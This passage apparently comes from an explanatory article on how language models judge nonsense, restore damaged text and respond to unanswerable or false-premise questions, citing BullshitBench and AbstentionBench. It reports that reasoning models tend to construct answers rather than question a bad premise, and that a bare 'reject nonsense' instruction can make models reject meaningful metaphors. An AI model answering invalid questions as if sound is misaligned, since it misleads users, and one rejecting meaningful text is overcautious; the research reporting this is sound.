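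The same models could often invent a situation in which a sentence made sense. Both workers gave "The thunderstorm runs the portrait" the lowest rating, then raised it to 6 after reading Llama's description of lightning that made the figures in a portrait seem to run. On average, such contexts raised the ratings from about 3.9 to 5.4. A prompt with only the instruction "reject text that makes no sense" could therefore make a model reject metaphors and other unusual but meaningful sentences. The workers' ratings agreed only weakly, so it would be hard to tell which rejections were wrong.

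Step-by-step reasoning seems to help models restore damaged text more than it helps them reject nonsense. In the experiment with four-character expressions, it improved restoration for eleven of the twelve models, and DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 20% to 62%. On BullshitBench, more reasoning did not reliably increase clear pushback, and for several model families it reduced it. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which includes questions with missing information or false premises, also concludes that reasoning models fail on unanswerable questions. Arena suggests that training for reasoning rewards models for solving any problem they receive, so they use the extra reasoning to construct an answer instead of checking whether the question is valid.
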